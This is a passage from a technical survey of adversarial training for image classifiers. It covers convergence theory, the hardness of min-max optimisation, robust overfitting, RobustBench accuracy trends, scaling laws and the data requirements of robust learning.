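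Most positive results therefore concern stationary points of the worst-case loss $\phi$, where no direction lowers $\phi$ at a nonzero rate. A stationary point can be useless. For example, a network with tanh activations and all weights set to zero ignores its input and gives every class the same probability. If the classes are equally common, the average gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so gradient descent would never leave this point.

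A third candidate is the local min-max point, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss while the attack stays fixed, and no small allowed change to the attack raises it while the weights stay fixed. A point can meet this condition even if other weights would give a much lower worst-case loss. An example is the loss used earlier to show an attack climbing the wrong peak, $g(\theta,\delta) = -\delta + \mathrm{ReLU}(4\delta-1) - \theta\delta$, with $\theta$ between $-0.9$ and $0.9$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The pair $\theta = -0.9$, $\delta = -1$ is a local min-max point with a loss of 0.1. The worst-case loss at that weight is 2.9, reached at $\delta = 1$, while the worst-case loss at $\theta = 0.5$ is 1.5.

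Jin and colleagues object that this notion comes from games in which both players move at once, whereas in adversarial training the attacker moves second and knows the weights. The best weights need not belong to a local min-max point. In their example, the loss is $0.2\,\theta\delta - \cos\delta$, where $\theta$ is the weight and $\delta$ is the attack. If $\delta$ ranges from $-4$ to $4$, the best weight is $\theta = 0$, where $\delta = \pi$ and $\delta = -\pi$ tie as the worst attacks. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is about $0.63$ at $\delta = \pi$ and $-0.63$ at $\delta = -\pi$, so an update based on either attack moves the weight away from the optimum.

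### Smooth losses and near-exact attacks

Jin and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the attacked loss reaches a nearly stationary point of $\phi$ if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, and if every attack comes within $\tau$ of the worst-case loss.

The kinks in $\phi$ make "nearly stationary" hard to define. The function $|\theta|$ has slope 1 at $\theta = 0.0001$, just as it does at $\theta = 100$, although the minimum is very close. The proof therefore measures progress on a smoothed version of $\phi$, the Moreau envelope:

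$$\phi_\lambda(\theta) = \min_{\theta'}\Big[\phi(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\theta-\theta'\|_2^2\Big].$$

For $|\theta|$ and $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the envelope is $\theta^2$ near zero, and its slope at 0.0001 is only 0.0002. In general, if the envelope's gradient is small at $\theta$, a nearly stationary point of $\phi$ is close by. This requires $\phi$ to be weakly convex, meaning that it becomes convex after adding a large enough multiple of $\|\theta\|_2^2$. Smoothness guarantees weak convexity because adding $\tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ makes the loss convex in the weights for each fixed attack, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

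After $T$ updates with step size $c/\sqrt{T+1}$, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\phi_{1/2\ell}(\bar\theta)\big\|_2^2 \ \le\ \frac{2\,\big(\phi_{1/2\ell}(\theta_0) - \min\phi + \ell G^2c^2\big)}{c\sqrt{T+1}} + 4\ell\tau ,$$

where $G$ bounds the slope of the loss and $\bar\theta$ is a random pick from the weights visited during training. More training shrinks the first term to zero but leaves $4\ell\tau$ unchanged. With $\ell = 10$, a guarantee that the gradient is below 0.1 would need attacks within 0.00025 of the maximum. If $4\ell\tau$ exceeds $G^2$, the theorem says nothing at all, because the envelope's gradient can never be longer than $G$ anyway. For a real network nobody knows $\tau$, since that would take the upper bound on the worst-case loss that attacks cannot supply.

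Real training also computes its gradients on random minibatches. For weakly convex functions in general, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) show in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* that random subgradients bring the envelope's gradient below a target $s$ in at most the order of $s^{-4}$ updates, so a target ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many.

Their proof treats each update as an approximate descent step on the envelope, which helps explain how adversarial training can make progress through updates that raise the worst-case loss. In the earlier two-weight example, $\phi(\theta) = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$, the first update raised $\phi$ from 0 to 0.3. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, that update lowers the envelope from $-0.25$ to $-0.31$, and the second update lowers it to $-0.45$.

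Networks with ReLU activations are not smooth, so these theorems don't cover them. *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* proves a result for a broad class of functions that can have kinks, including almost every loss used in practice. The method finds an exact maximiser at each step and uses step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity. If the weights stay bounded, the worst-case loss converges, and every limit point satisfies a stationarity condition, namely that some weighted average of the gradients with respect to the weights, taken at the maximisers, is zero.

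At a kink, the method must use a generalised gradient whose $\delta$ part is zero. For the earlier loss $\tfrac12\theta - |\delta - \theta|$, this rule gives $\tfrac12$, the true gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem is general, but it gives no convergence rate and still requires exact maximisers.

### Measuring whether the attack has converged

If the quality of the attack limits the quality of the result, it would help to measure it during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a first-order stationarity condition (FOSC). It is the largest further gain that the local gradient $g$ promises anywhere in the ball:

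$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} (\delta'-\delta)\cdot g \;=\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta\cdot g .$$

The FOSC value $c(\delta)$ is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every coordinate is at the limit towards which the gradient points. If the loss were concave in $\delta$, the attack would fall short of the maximum by at most $c(\delta)$, so a small value would provide the $\tau$ that the previous theorem needs. Without concavity, a small value does not guarantee that the attack is close to the maximum. For example, FOSC is zero at the lower peak of the one-dimensional loss with peaks of height 1 and 2.

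Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and grouped the attacked images by FOSC. As FOSC decreased, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly. When they varied the step size of the training attack, the settings that gave the most robust networks also had FOSC values closest to zero, although the loss distributions were almost identical.

They also found that attacks converged well early in training and less well later. This suggested that strong attacks are unnecessary at the start, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the later PGD attacks converged better. Their full method stops PGD on each image once FOSC drops below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero over the course of training. They prove a convergence guarantee for this schedule by treating an attack with small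 FOSC as an approximate maximiser. That step requires some form of concavity, which cannot be verified by running PGD.

### A penalty that makes the inner problem easy

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the inner problem until it becomes concave. They remove the hard limit on the attacker and charge for distance instead. With a squared Euclidean cost, the penalised loss is

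$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; x) = \max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big].$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $K$, and the penalty curves downwards at rate $\gamma$. If $\gamma > K$, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the penalized loss is strongly concave in the input and has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly.

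For example, the loss $\sin\delta$ has $K = 1$. With $\gamma = 2$, $\sin\delta - \delta^2$ has one peak, at about $\delta = 0.45$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the function has several peaks, and gradient ascent may end on a lower one.

A single maximiser also makes the outer objective differentiable, by Danskin's theorem. Sinha and colleagues can therefore prove convergence for the gradient of the penalised risk itself, at the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate as for ordinary non-convex training. An attack that falls short of the maximum by $\tau$ again leaves an error floor, here proportional to $\tau/(\gamma - K)$. Their training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

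At the peak, the loss gradient balances the penalty's gradient, so the attacker moves the input a distance of exactly $\|\nabla_x L\|_2/\gamma$. However, $\gamma$ must exceed $K$, so the theorem only covers distances below $\|\nabla_x L\|_2/K$. Sinha and colleagues claim robustness only for small to moderate changes.

Their method also yields a distributional certificate, an upper bound on the average loss after an adversary has shifted the whole data distribution. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, the loss at a moved input $x'$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta;x) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2$. Averaging over the data gives

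$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,[L] \ \le\ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\,[\phi_\gamma]$$

for every distribution $P$ that the adversary can reach from $\mathcal D$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$. This set of distributions is a Wasserstein ball. Carrying the bound from training examples over to the true distribution takes an additional statistical argument.

An $\ell_2$ attack of radius $r$ on every image has an average transport cost of at most $r^2/2$, so the certificate also bounds the ordinary robust risk. For a radius of 0.5, the cost is 0.125, and since the bound is useful only below $\log 2$, $\gamma$ must be less than about 5.5. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74 and a cost of 1.51, so $\gamma$ must be less than 0.46. The curvature $K$ must be smaller still, which requires an extremely smooth network.

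The certificate is only as reliable as the value of $K$. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately by computing second derivatives at the training examples, which leaves the points between them unchecked. ReLU networks are excluded, and computing the penalised maximum for them is NP-hard. Smoother activations such as the exponential linear unit avoid that problem.

### Very wide networks

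Other theorems assume the usual attacker but restrict the network. If a hidden layer has enough units, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the training data. Near the initial weights, the network's output is then almost linear in the weights, so the cross-entropy loss is almost convex in them. The earlier convergence argument for convex losses roughly applies.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) describes two results of this kind. Gao and co-authors proved in 2019 that training reaches a small robust training error for smooth activations, but their proof needs a network width that grows exponentially with the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and even $2^{3072}$ has 925 digits. In 2020, Zhang and co-authors reduced the required width from exponential to polynomial and extended the result to ReLU networks.

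Both results bound the training error under whichever attack the loop uses, but they don't establish how well that attack solves the inner problem. A network trained against FGSM could therefore satisfy such a bound and still have no robustness to PGD.

### A proof that includes the PGD attack

Mianjy and Arora set out to prove convergence for the attack and the weight update together, for a network of any width. Their network sorts inputs into two classes and has one hidden layer. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. Training changes only the hidden layer.

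They first change the loss that the attack maximises. Let $z$ be the network's score for the correct class, positive when the classification is right. The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The attack uses its reflection about the origin instead:

$$\ell_-(z) = -\log(1+e^{z}).$$

The usual loss and the reflected loss both fall as $z$ rises, so they have the same worst attack. The reflected loss is a lower bound on the error count, which is 1 when $z$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so an attack that raised it above zero would guarantee an error. In practice it never gets above zero, and the proof relies on its gradient instead. When the network is very confident, the gradient of the usual loss almost vanishes, but the reflected loss has a slope of almost exactly $-1$, so the attack keeps moving. For PGD with sign steps, the reflection changes nothing but rounding errors, because it rescales the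 gradient without changing any signs. In the experiments, too, it hardly affects the trained networks.

The attack theorem applies to inputs where some allowed change causes a sufficiently confident error. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, PGD on the reflected loss satisfies

$$p^* \ \le\ 2\,p_{\text{PGD}} + \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\eta T},$$

where $p^*$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class under the best such attack, and $p_{\text{PGD}}$ is the same probability under PGD. If the best attack reaches 0.9, a long PGD run is guaranteed to reach about 0.45, which would not yet flip the classification.

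For the complete loop, Mianjy and Arora also assume that a straight line (in higher dimensions, a flat plane) separates the two classes with a margin $m$ wider than the attack radius $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training then needs at most about $m^2/(m-\varepsilon)^2$ times as many weight updates as ordinary training. This bound is 4 when the attack radius is half the margin and 100 when it is nine tenths of the margin. They acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

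The guarantee is limited because it counts only errors above a confidence threshold. If the network is scaled so that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $r$, the theorem counts an input only when an attack pushes its score below $-2\varepsilon(1-\alpha)$. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon$, so the score before the attack must have been below $\varepsilon(2\alpha-1)$. This bound is negative for any slope $\alpha$ under one half, and typical slopes are around 0.01. For such networks, the theorem therefore counts only errors that the network already makes without an attack.

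A corollary extends the result to an arbitrarily low threshold, but only by shrinking the network's output in proportion, so the limitation remains. The guarantee covers all errors only for $\alpha = 1$, where the network is linear. An intermediate step of the proof is more useful because it shows that training makes the average wrong-class probability as small as desired under whichever attack the training loop uses. If that attack were exact, this would amount to full robustness on separable data, but a proof that PGD comes close enough to an exact attack is still missing.

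### Exact learning curves

For simpler models, the entire course of training can be predicted. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies single-index models, whose output depends on the input only through one weighted sum $w\cdot x$. The data come from two Gaussian clusters, and each update uses a fresh example. As the number of input values grows, the random path of the robust risk approaches a deterministic curve described by a system of differential equations.

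The inner problem has an exact solution here, since an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can shift the weighted sum by anything up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. For least squares with prediction error $r = w\cdot x - y$, the worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2 .$$

Sabelli proves that, for data from a single cluster, no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights move steadily closer to the best ones. A suitable constant rate does guarantee this in ordinary least squares without noise, where every example has zero error at the best weights, so the updates die out. The formula suggests that the robust problem differs because the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ keeps individual gradients away from zero even when $r = 0$, so the updates keep moving the weights. Adversarial training behaves like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a penalty on $\|w\|_2^2$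 that both adapt during training.

Convergence can also be too slow to matter. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies ordinary gradient descent, without attacks, on a network with two ReLU units and two training points. Once the network classifies both points correctly, further training moves its decision threshold towards the midpoint between them, which is the most robust position.

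For almost every starting point, the remaining distance after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. It shrinks this slowly because the threshold is a ratio whose numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as $\ln t$. Adversarial training directly pushes the threshold to move, so it may well be faster, but the example shows that a limit theorem without a rate guarantees little about a finite training run.

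### How hard it is to find a local min-max point

All the positive results above restrict the loss, the network or the data, or assume a near-perfect attack. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) drops these assumptions and proves that finding an approximate local min-max point of a smooth function is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems, including finding a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate local min-max points would therefore yield one for every problem in the class.

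A second theorem in the same work needs no assumption about PPAD. It shows that any algorithm that can only query the function and its gradient, as gradient methods do, needs exponentially many queries to find an approximate local min-max point. The number is exponential in at least one of the dimension, the inverse of the accuracy, and the two constants that bound the function's slope and smoothness. Gradient descent needs only polynomially many queries to find an approximate local minimum.

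One reason for the difference is that gradient descent lowers the loss at every step, while updating both players at once does not, in general, steadily lower any such quantity. On the function $\theta\delta$, with both variables unbounded, simultaneous gradient steps with step size 0.1, down in $\theta$ and up in $\delta$, spiral outwards, and the squared distance from the solution at $(0,0)$ grows by 1% per step. Free adversarial training, which takes both gradients from the same pass, most closely resembles this procedure.

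However, the 2020 theorems do not apply to adversarial training, because they are for problems with coupled constraints, where the values available to the maximiser depend on the minimiser's choice. Adversarial training has separate constraints, called product constraints, since the attacker has the same $\varepsilon$-ball around each image whatever the weights are.

The proof depends on the coupling constraint, which forces $x$ and $y$ to stay close together. The objective has the form $F(x)\cdot(x-y)$. The maximiser's gradient is $-F(x)$, and the minimiser's is $F(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x-y$, which the constraint keeps small. Any local solution therefore solves a problem about $F$ that is known to be hard. Without the constraint, the extra term can be large and the argument fails.

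Coupled constraints can make otherwise easy min-max problems hard. The hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues holds even for functions that are concave in the maximiser's variable, which known algorithms handle efficiently when the constraints are separate. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extends the result to functions that are linear in each player's variables, if the players face different coupled constraints.

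The case of separate constraints stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that it is also PPAD-hard, even when every variable ranges from 0 to 1. Earlier hardness proofs for games made one player imitate the other. That fails in a min-max problem because the players have opposite goals, so if one gains by imitating, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combined two hard problems in one function. At any local min-max point, either the variables encode a consistent state of a logic circuit, which solves the first problem, or some of the two players' variables nearly coincide, which solves the second.

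Three months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved the matching result for gradient methods. With separate constraints, any algorithm that queries the function and its gradient needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, even with unlimited computation between queries.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also covers quadratic functions and points out that the hardness proofs require an accuracy that tightens as the number of variables grows. A fixed, rough accuracy might therefore still be achievable.

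*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the problem is CLS-hard even when each player has a single variable between 0 and 1. CLS is a smaller class inside PPAD that captures the difficulty of finding stationary points by gradient descent. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{s}$ queries to reach accuracy $s$. For an accuracy of one in a million, that is about a thousand queries, up to a constant factor, so this bound alone would not be an obstacle in practice.

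Finding a local min-max point under separate constraints has therefore been proved hard for smooth functions in general, but this hardness may not carry over to adversarial training. The functions in the proofs encode circuits and similar puzzles, and the losses of image classifiers may be much easier. A local min-max point is also the wrong target for a defender, as shown by the earlier example, where the apparent loss was 0.1 and the true worst case was 2.9. The theorem of Jin and colleagues does not contradict these results, because it takes the worst attack as given.

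| Source | Assumption | Result | What practice violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues; Davis and Drusvyatskiy | Smooth loss; attack near the true maximum | Nearly stationary point of the worst-case loss | ReLU kinks; unknown attack error |
| *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* | Exact maximisers; bounded weights | Limit points meet a stationarity condition, at no stated rate | PGD is not exact |
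| Sinha and colleagues | Smooth loss; heavy penalty on distance | Stationary point of the penalised risk; bound on average loss | ReLU kinks; larger radii; unknown curvature |
| Gao and co-authors; Zhang and co-authors | Very wide network; weights stay near their start | Low training error under the attack used | Ordinary widths; weights move far |
| Mianjy and Arora | One hidden layer; linearly separable data | Low error under the loop's own attack | Deep networks; images are not linearly separable |
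| Sabelli | Single-index model; Gaussian data; exact attack | Exact learning curves | Deep networks; real images |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni | Any smooth function; separate constraints | Local min-max points are PPAD-hard to find | Real losses may be easier than the worst case |

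## Robust accuracy on data not seen in training

A network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail against attacks on new ones, and this gap is unusually large in adversarial training. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a loss of 0.022 on attacked training images, which means it misclassified at most about 3% of them. It misclassified 54% of attacked test images. Its accuracy under attack fell by about 50 points between training and test data, compared with at most 13 points on clean images.

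### Robust overfitting

Part of this gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The error on attacked test images fell to its lowest point, roughly 47%, shortly after the first cut, then rose back above 50% while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice et al. found the same pattern, known as robust overfitting, on other image datasets and with $\ell_2$ attacks. It surprised many people because image classifiers in ordinary training can usually fit their training data perfectly without getting worse on test data.

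The remedy that takes the least computation is early stopping, which means holding back some training images, attacking them after each epoch, and keeping the weights that do best on them. Rice and colleagues compared this with several standard regularisers, including penalties on large weights, cutout (blanking out a random square of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images). None clearly beat early stopping. Cutout and mixup ended near 49% robust error, against about 47% for early stopping. Only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, reached a much lower error, about 40% at its best checkpoint, but its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

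The effect of early stopping changed how people interpreted earlier progress. RobustBench lists the early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues at 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 53.08% of the original TRADES network. The early-stopped network is twice as wide, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, but much of what had looked like the benefit of a new objective was available by stopping training at the right time.

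Later methods reduced the decline in robust accuracy late in training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the attacked loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy under PGD training fell from 53% at the best checkpoint to 44% at the end, but stayed near 55% with weight perturbation. Averaging the weights over training also helps. Another explanation attributes the decline to the loss that the attack maximises rather than to a shortage of data, but extra data has worked best so far. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust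 Classifier Training*, call training on images from diffusion models arguably the most effective remedy to date.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table tracks robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using figures from RobustBench. These are usually AutoAttack results, but where another attack lowered accuracy further, RobustBench uses that result.

| Year | Main change | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
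|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 500,000 real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra photographs | real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Images from a diffusion model | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | A better diffusion model | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
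| 2024 | Model and data sizes chosen by scaling laws | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The first large gain in robust accuracy from extra data came with *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). An ordinary classifier labelled half a million extra photographs, and adversarial training then used those labels as if they were correct. From 2021, images generated by diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, could replace the extra photographs.

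The quality of the generated images matters at least as much as their number. With a WideResNet-28-10 network (28 layers, ten times the standard width), a million generated images gave 60.73% robust accuracy and 100 million gave 63.38%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) later reported 67.31% with only 20 million images from a newer generator.

The best entry in the ranking that uses no extra images, real or generated, has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. So roughly half of the 30-point gain since 2018 came from better training methods and larger networks, and the other half needed more images as well. These contributions are hard to separate further because large networks benefit most from large datasets.

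### Scaling laws and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the last record in the table and tried to predict how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. To the results they fitted

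$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $L$ is the TRADES loss on test data. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The floor $E$ remains however large both become. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images.

According to the formula, the best way to use a fixed amount of computation with good images is to increase network size and dataset size at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

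The forecasts for further scaling are discouraging. The record run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. With images of FID 1.76, close to the best available, the fitted loss would still be 0.61 after $10^{25}$ operations, and its lower limit is 0.56. Perfect images would reduce that limit to 0.48, so better image generators could help more than any amount of computation beyond $10^{25}$ operations. With perfect images, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

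The researchers then examined whether flaws in the networks explained the 10% gap between the predicted ceiling and perfect accuracy. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, counting images it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and were right about 64% of the time. If people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly. In 39% of those, the attacked image looked like a different object, and most people gave it the same label as the network, which had been scored as an error. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49%.

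The two figures of about 90% measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack targeted the network, not the human volunteers, who might have done worse against an attack designed for them. The volunteers also got roughly one in ten of the clean images wrong, so the attack doesn't account for all of their shortfall. The predicted ceiling extrapolates the results of one family of networks across nine orders of magnitude. The finding about invalid images is more solid. If an attack within 8/255 can make a horse look like something else to people, a network with perfect robust accuracy would still have to call that image a horse, and it isn't clear that anyone should want this.

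### The best results by late 2026

Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 95.76% on clean images, in a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking is out of date. It still listed the 2024 network first in April 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) notes that the newest model anywhere on the site dates from 2024. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) also still gave 74% as the state of the art.

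Their recipe depended on long training. A large transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is customary for CIFAR-10, the longer run processed 500 million images, as many as the run that set the 2024 record. The improvement of 1.26 points over that record is about twice the standard error expected for the difference between two independent tests on 10,000 images each. It is probably real, but small compared with the gains of earlier years.

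Some reported gains in robust accuracy disappear when the attack is adapted to the defense. MeanSparse, a layer added to an already trained network, removes small variations in the network's internal features. Adding it to the 2024 record network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the new layer lowered accuracy to 73.10%, which is below the 73.71% measured without the layer.

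Defences that use randomness need similarly careful testing. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add noise to each image and then smooth it, both in training and at test time. For a small adversarially trained network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. Under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the random noise, accuracy was 62.36%, so more than half of the apparent gain disappeared. For this reason, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness.

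On ImageNet, where the standard radius is 4/255, Bunzel lists the best RobustBench result as 62.12% robust accuracy, with 78.80% clean accuracy. This is another MeanSparse network, so an adapted attack might lower the robust figure. Here too, a better result exists outside the ranking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%.

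Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that RobustBench networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about 45%.

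### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a simple setting in which the extra need for data can be calculated. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed, unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A learner sees $n$ labelled examples and has to find a good classifier.

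Suppose $d$ is 100 million, every entry of $\theta^*$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 50$. Any single input value is nearly useless because its noise is 50 times as large as its signal. But a learner who has seen one example can use $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the score for the correct class then averages $10^8$ with a standard deviation of about $2.5 \times 10^7$. The average is four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is wrong only about three times in 100,000.

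An attacker who can shift every input value by up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$ can lower the score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The entries of $w$ are mostly noise, with an average size of about 40, so the attack can lower the score by about $0.25 \times 40 \times 10^8 = 10^9$. This is ten times the average score, so the attack practically always succeeds.

Averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples leaves the signal in $w$ unchanged and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The attack's effect has to fall by a factor of ten, so the learner needs slightly more than 100 examples. A highly robust classifier exists, since the same attack would lower the score by only a quarter if $w = \theta^*$, but the learner can't find it from one example.

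In general, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in any dimension, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that this requirement is nearly unavoidable, because every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half when it is given fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples.

The gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can undo the attack by first rounding each value, and robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Handwritten digits resemble this model, which is consistent with MNIST networks losing much less robust accuracy between training and test images.

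The Gaussian model also explains why unlabelled photographs help, because robust learning in this model needs many inputs but very few labels. The classifier learned from a single labelled example is already right 99.997% of the time on clean inputs, so it can label the next hundred examples almost without error. Averaging those gives a robust classifier.

The benefit of generated images is harder to explain. The diffusion model behind the 2023 result learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs, so its output can't add information about the classes beyond what those photographs contain. A lower bound like the one above covers any algorithm that starts from $n$ examples, including one that first trains an image generator and then a classifier. If that procedure reaches 71%, then 50,000 photographs are enough for 71%, and ordinary adversarial training uses them poorly. In tests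 by Wu and colleagues, a mid-sized transformer reached 56.9% under 40-step PGD when trained on the photographs alone and 73.6% when trained on generated images alone.

### What can be learned in principle

Beyond the special case of the Gaussian model, a more general theory covers which families of classifiers can be learned robustly. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a family can label in every possible way. If this number is finite, then in ordinary learning, with enough examples, the classifier with the fewest training errors will be nearly as accurate as the best in the family.

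In *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever set of changes the attacker may use. Their learner combines many classifiers by majority vote and is improper, meaning that it may return a classifier outside the original family. They also constructed families with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner, which must return a member of the family, can learn robustly.

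The construction uses $3m$ inputs. An attacker can fool each classifier in the family on exactly $m$ of them, and every choice of $m$ inputs corresponds to some classifier. The data come from $2m$ inputs on which one particular classifier is robust. A learner that has seen only $m$ examples can't tell which of the remaining inputs the data can include, so the classifier it picks from the family will probably be vulnerable on many of those. A majority vote among many classifiers avoids this problem because an attacker can fool only about a third of them on any input, which leaves the majority correct on all $3m$.

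Adversarial training is a proper learner, because it returns one setting of the weights of a chosen network. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for it based on VC dimension alone. The families in the proof are artificial, and a larger network can compute the vote of several smaller ones, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training fails on real images. The positive half of the theorem is also of little practical use, since the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

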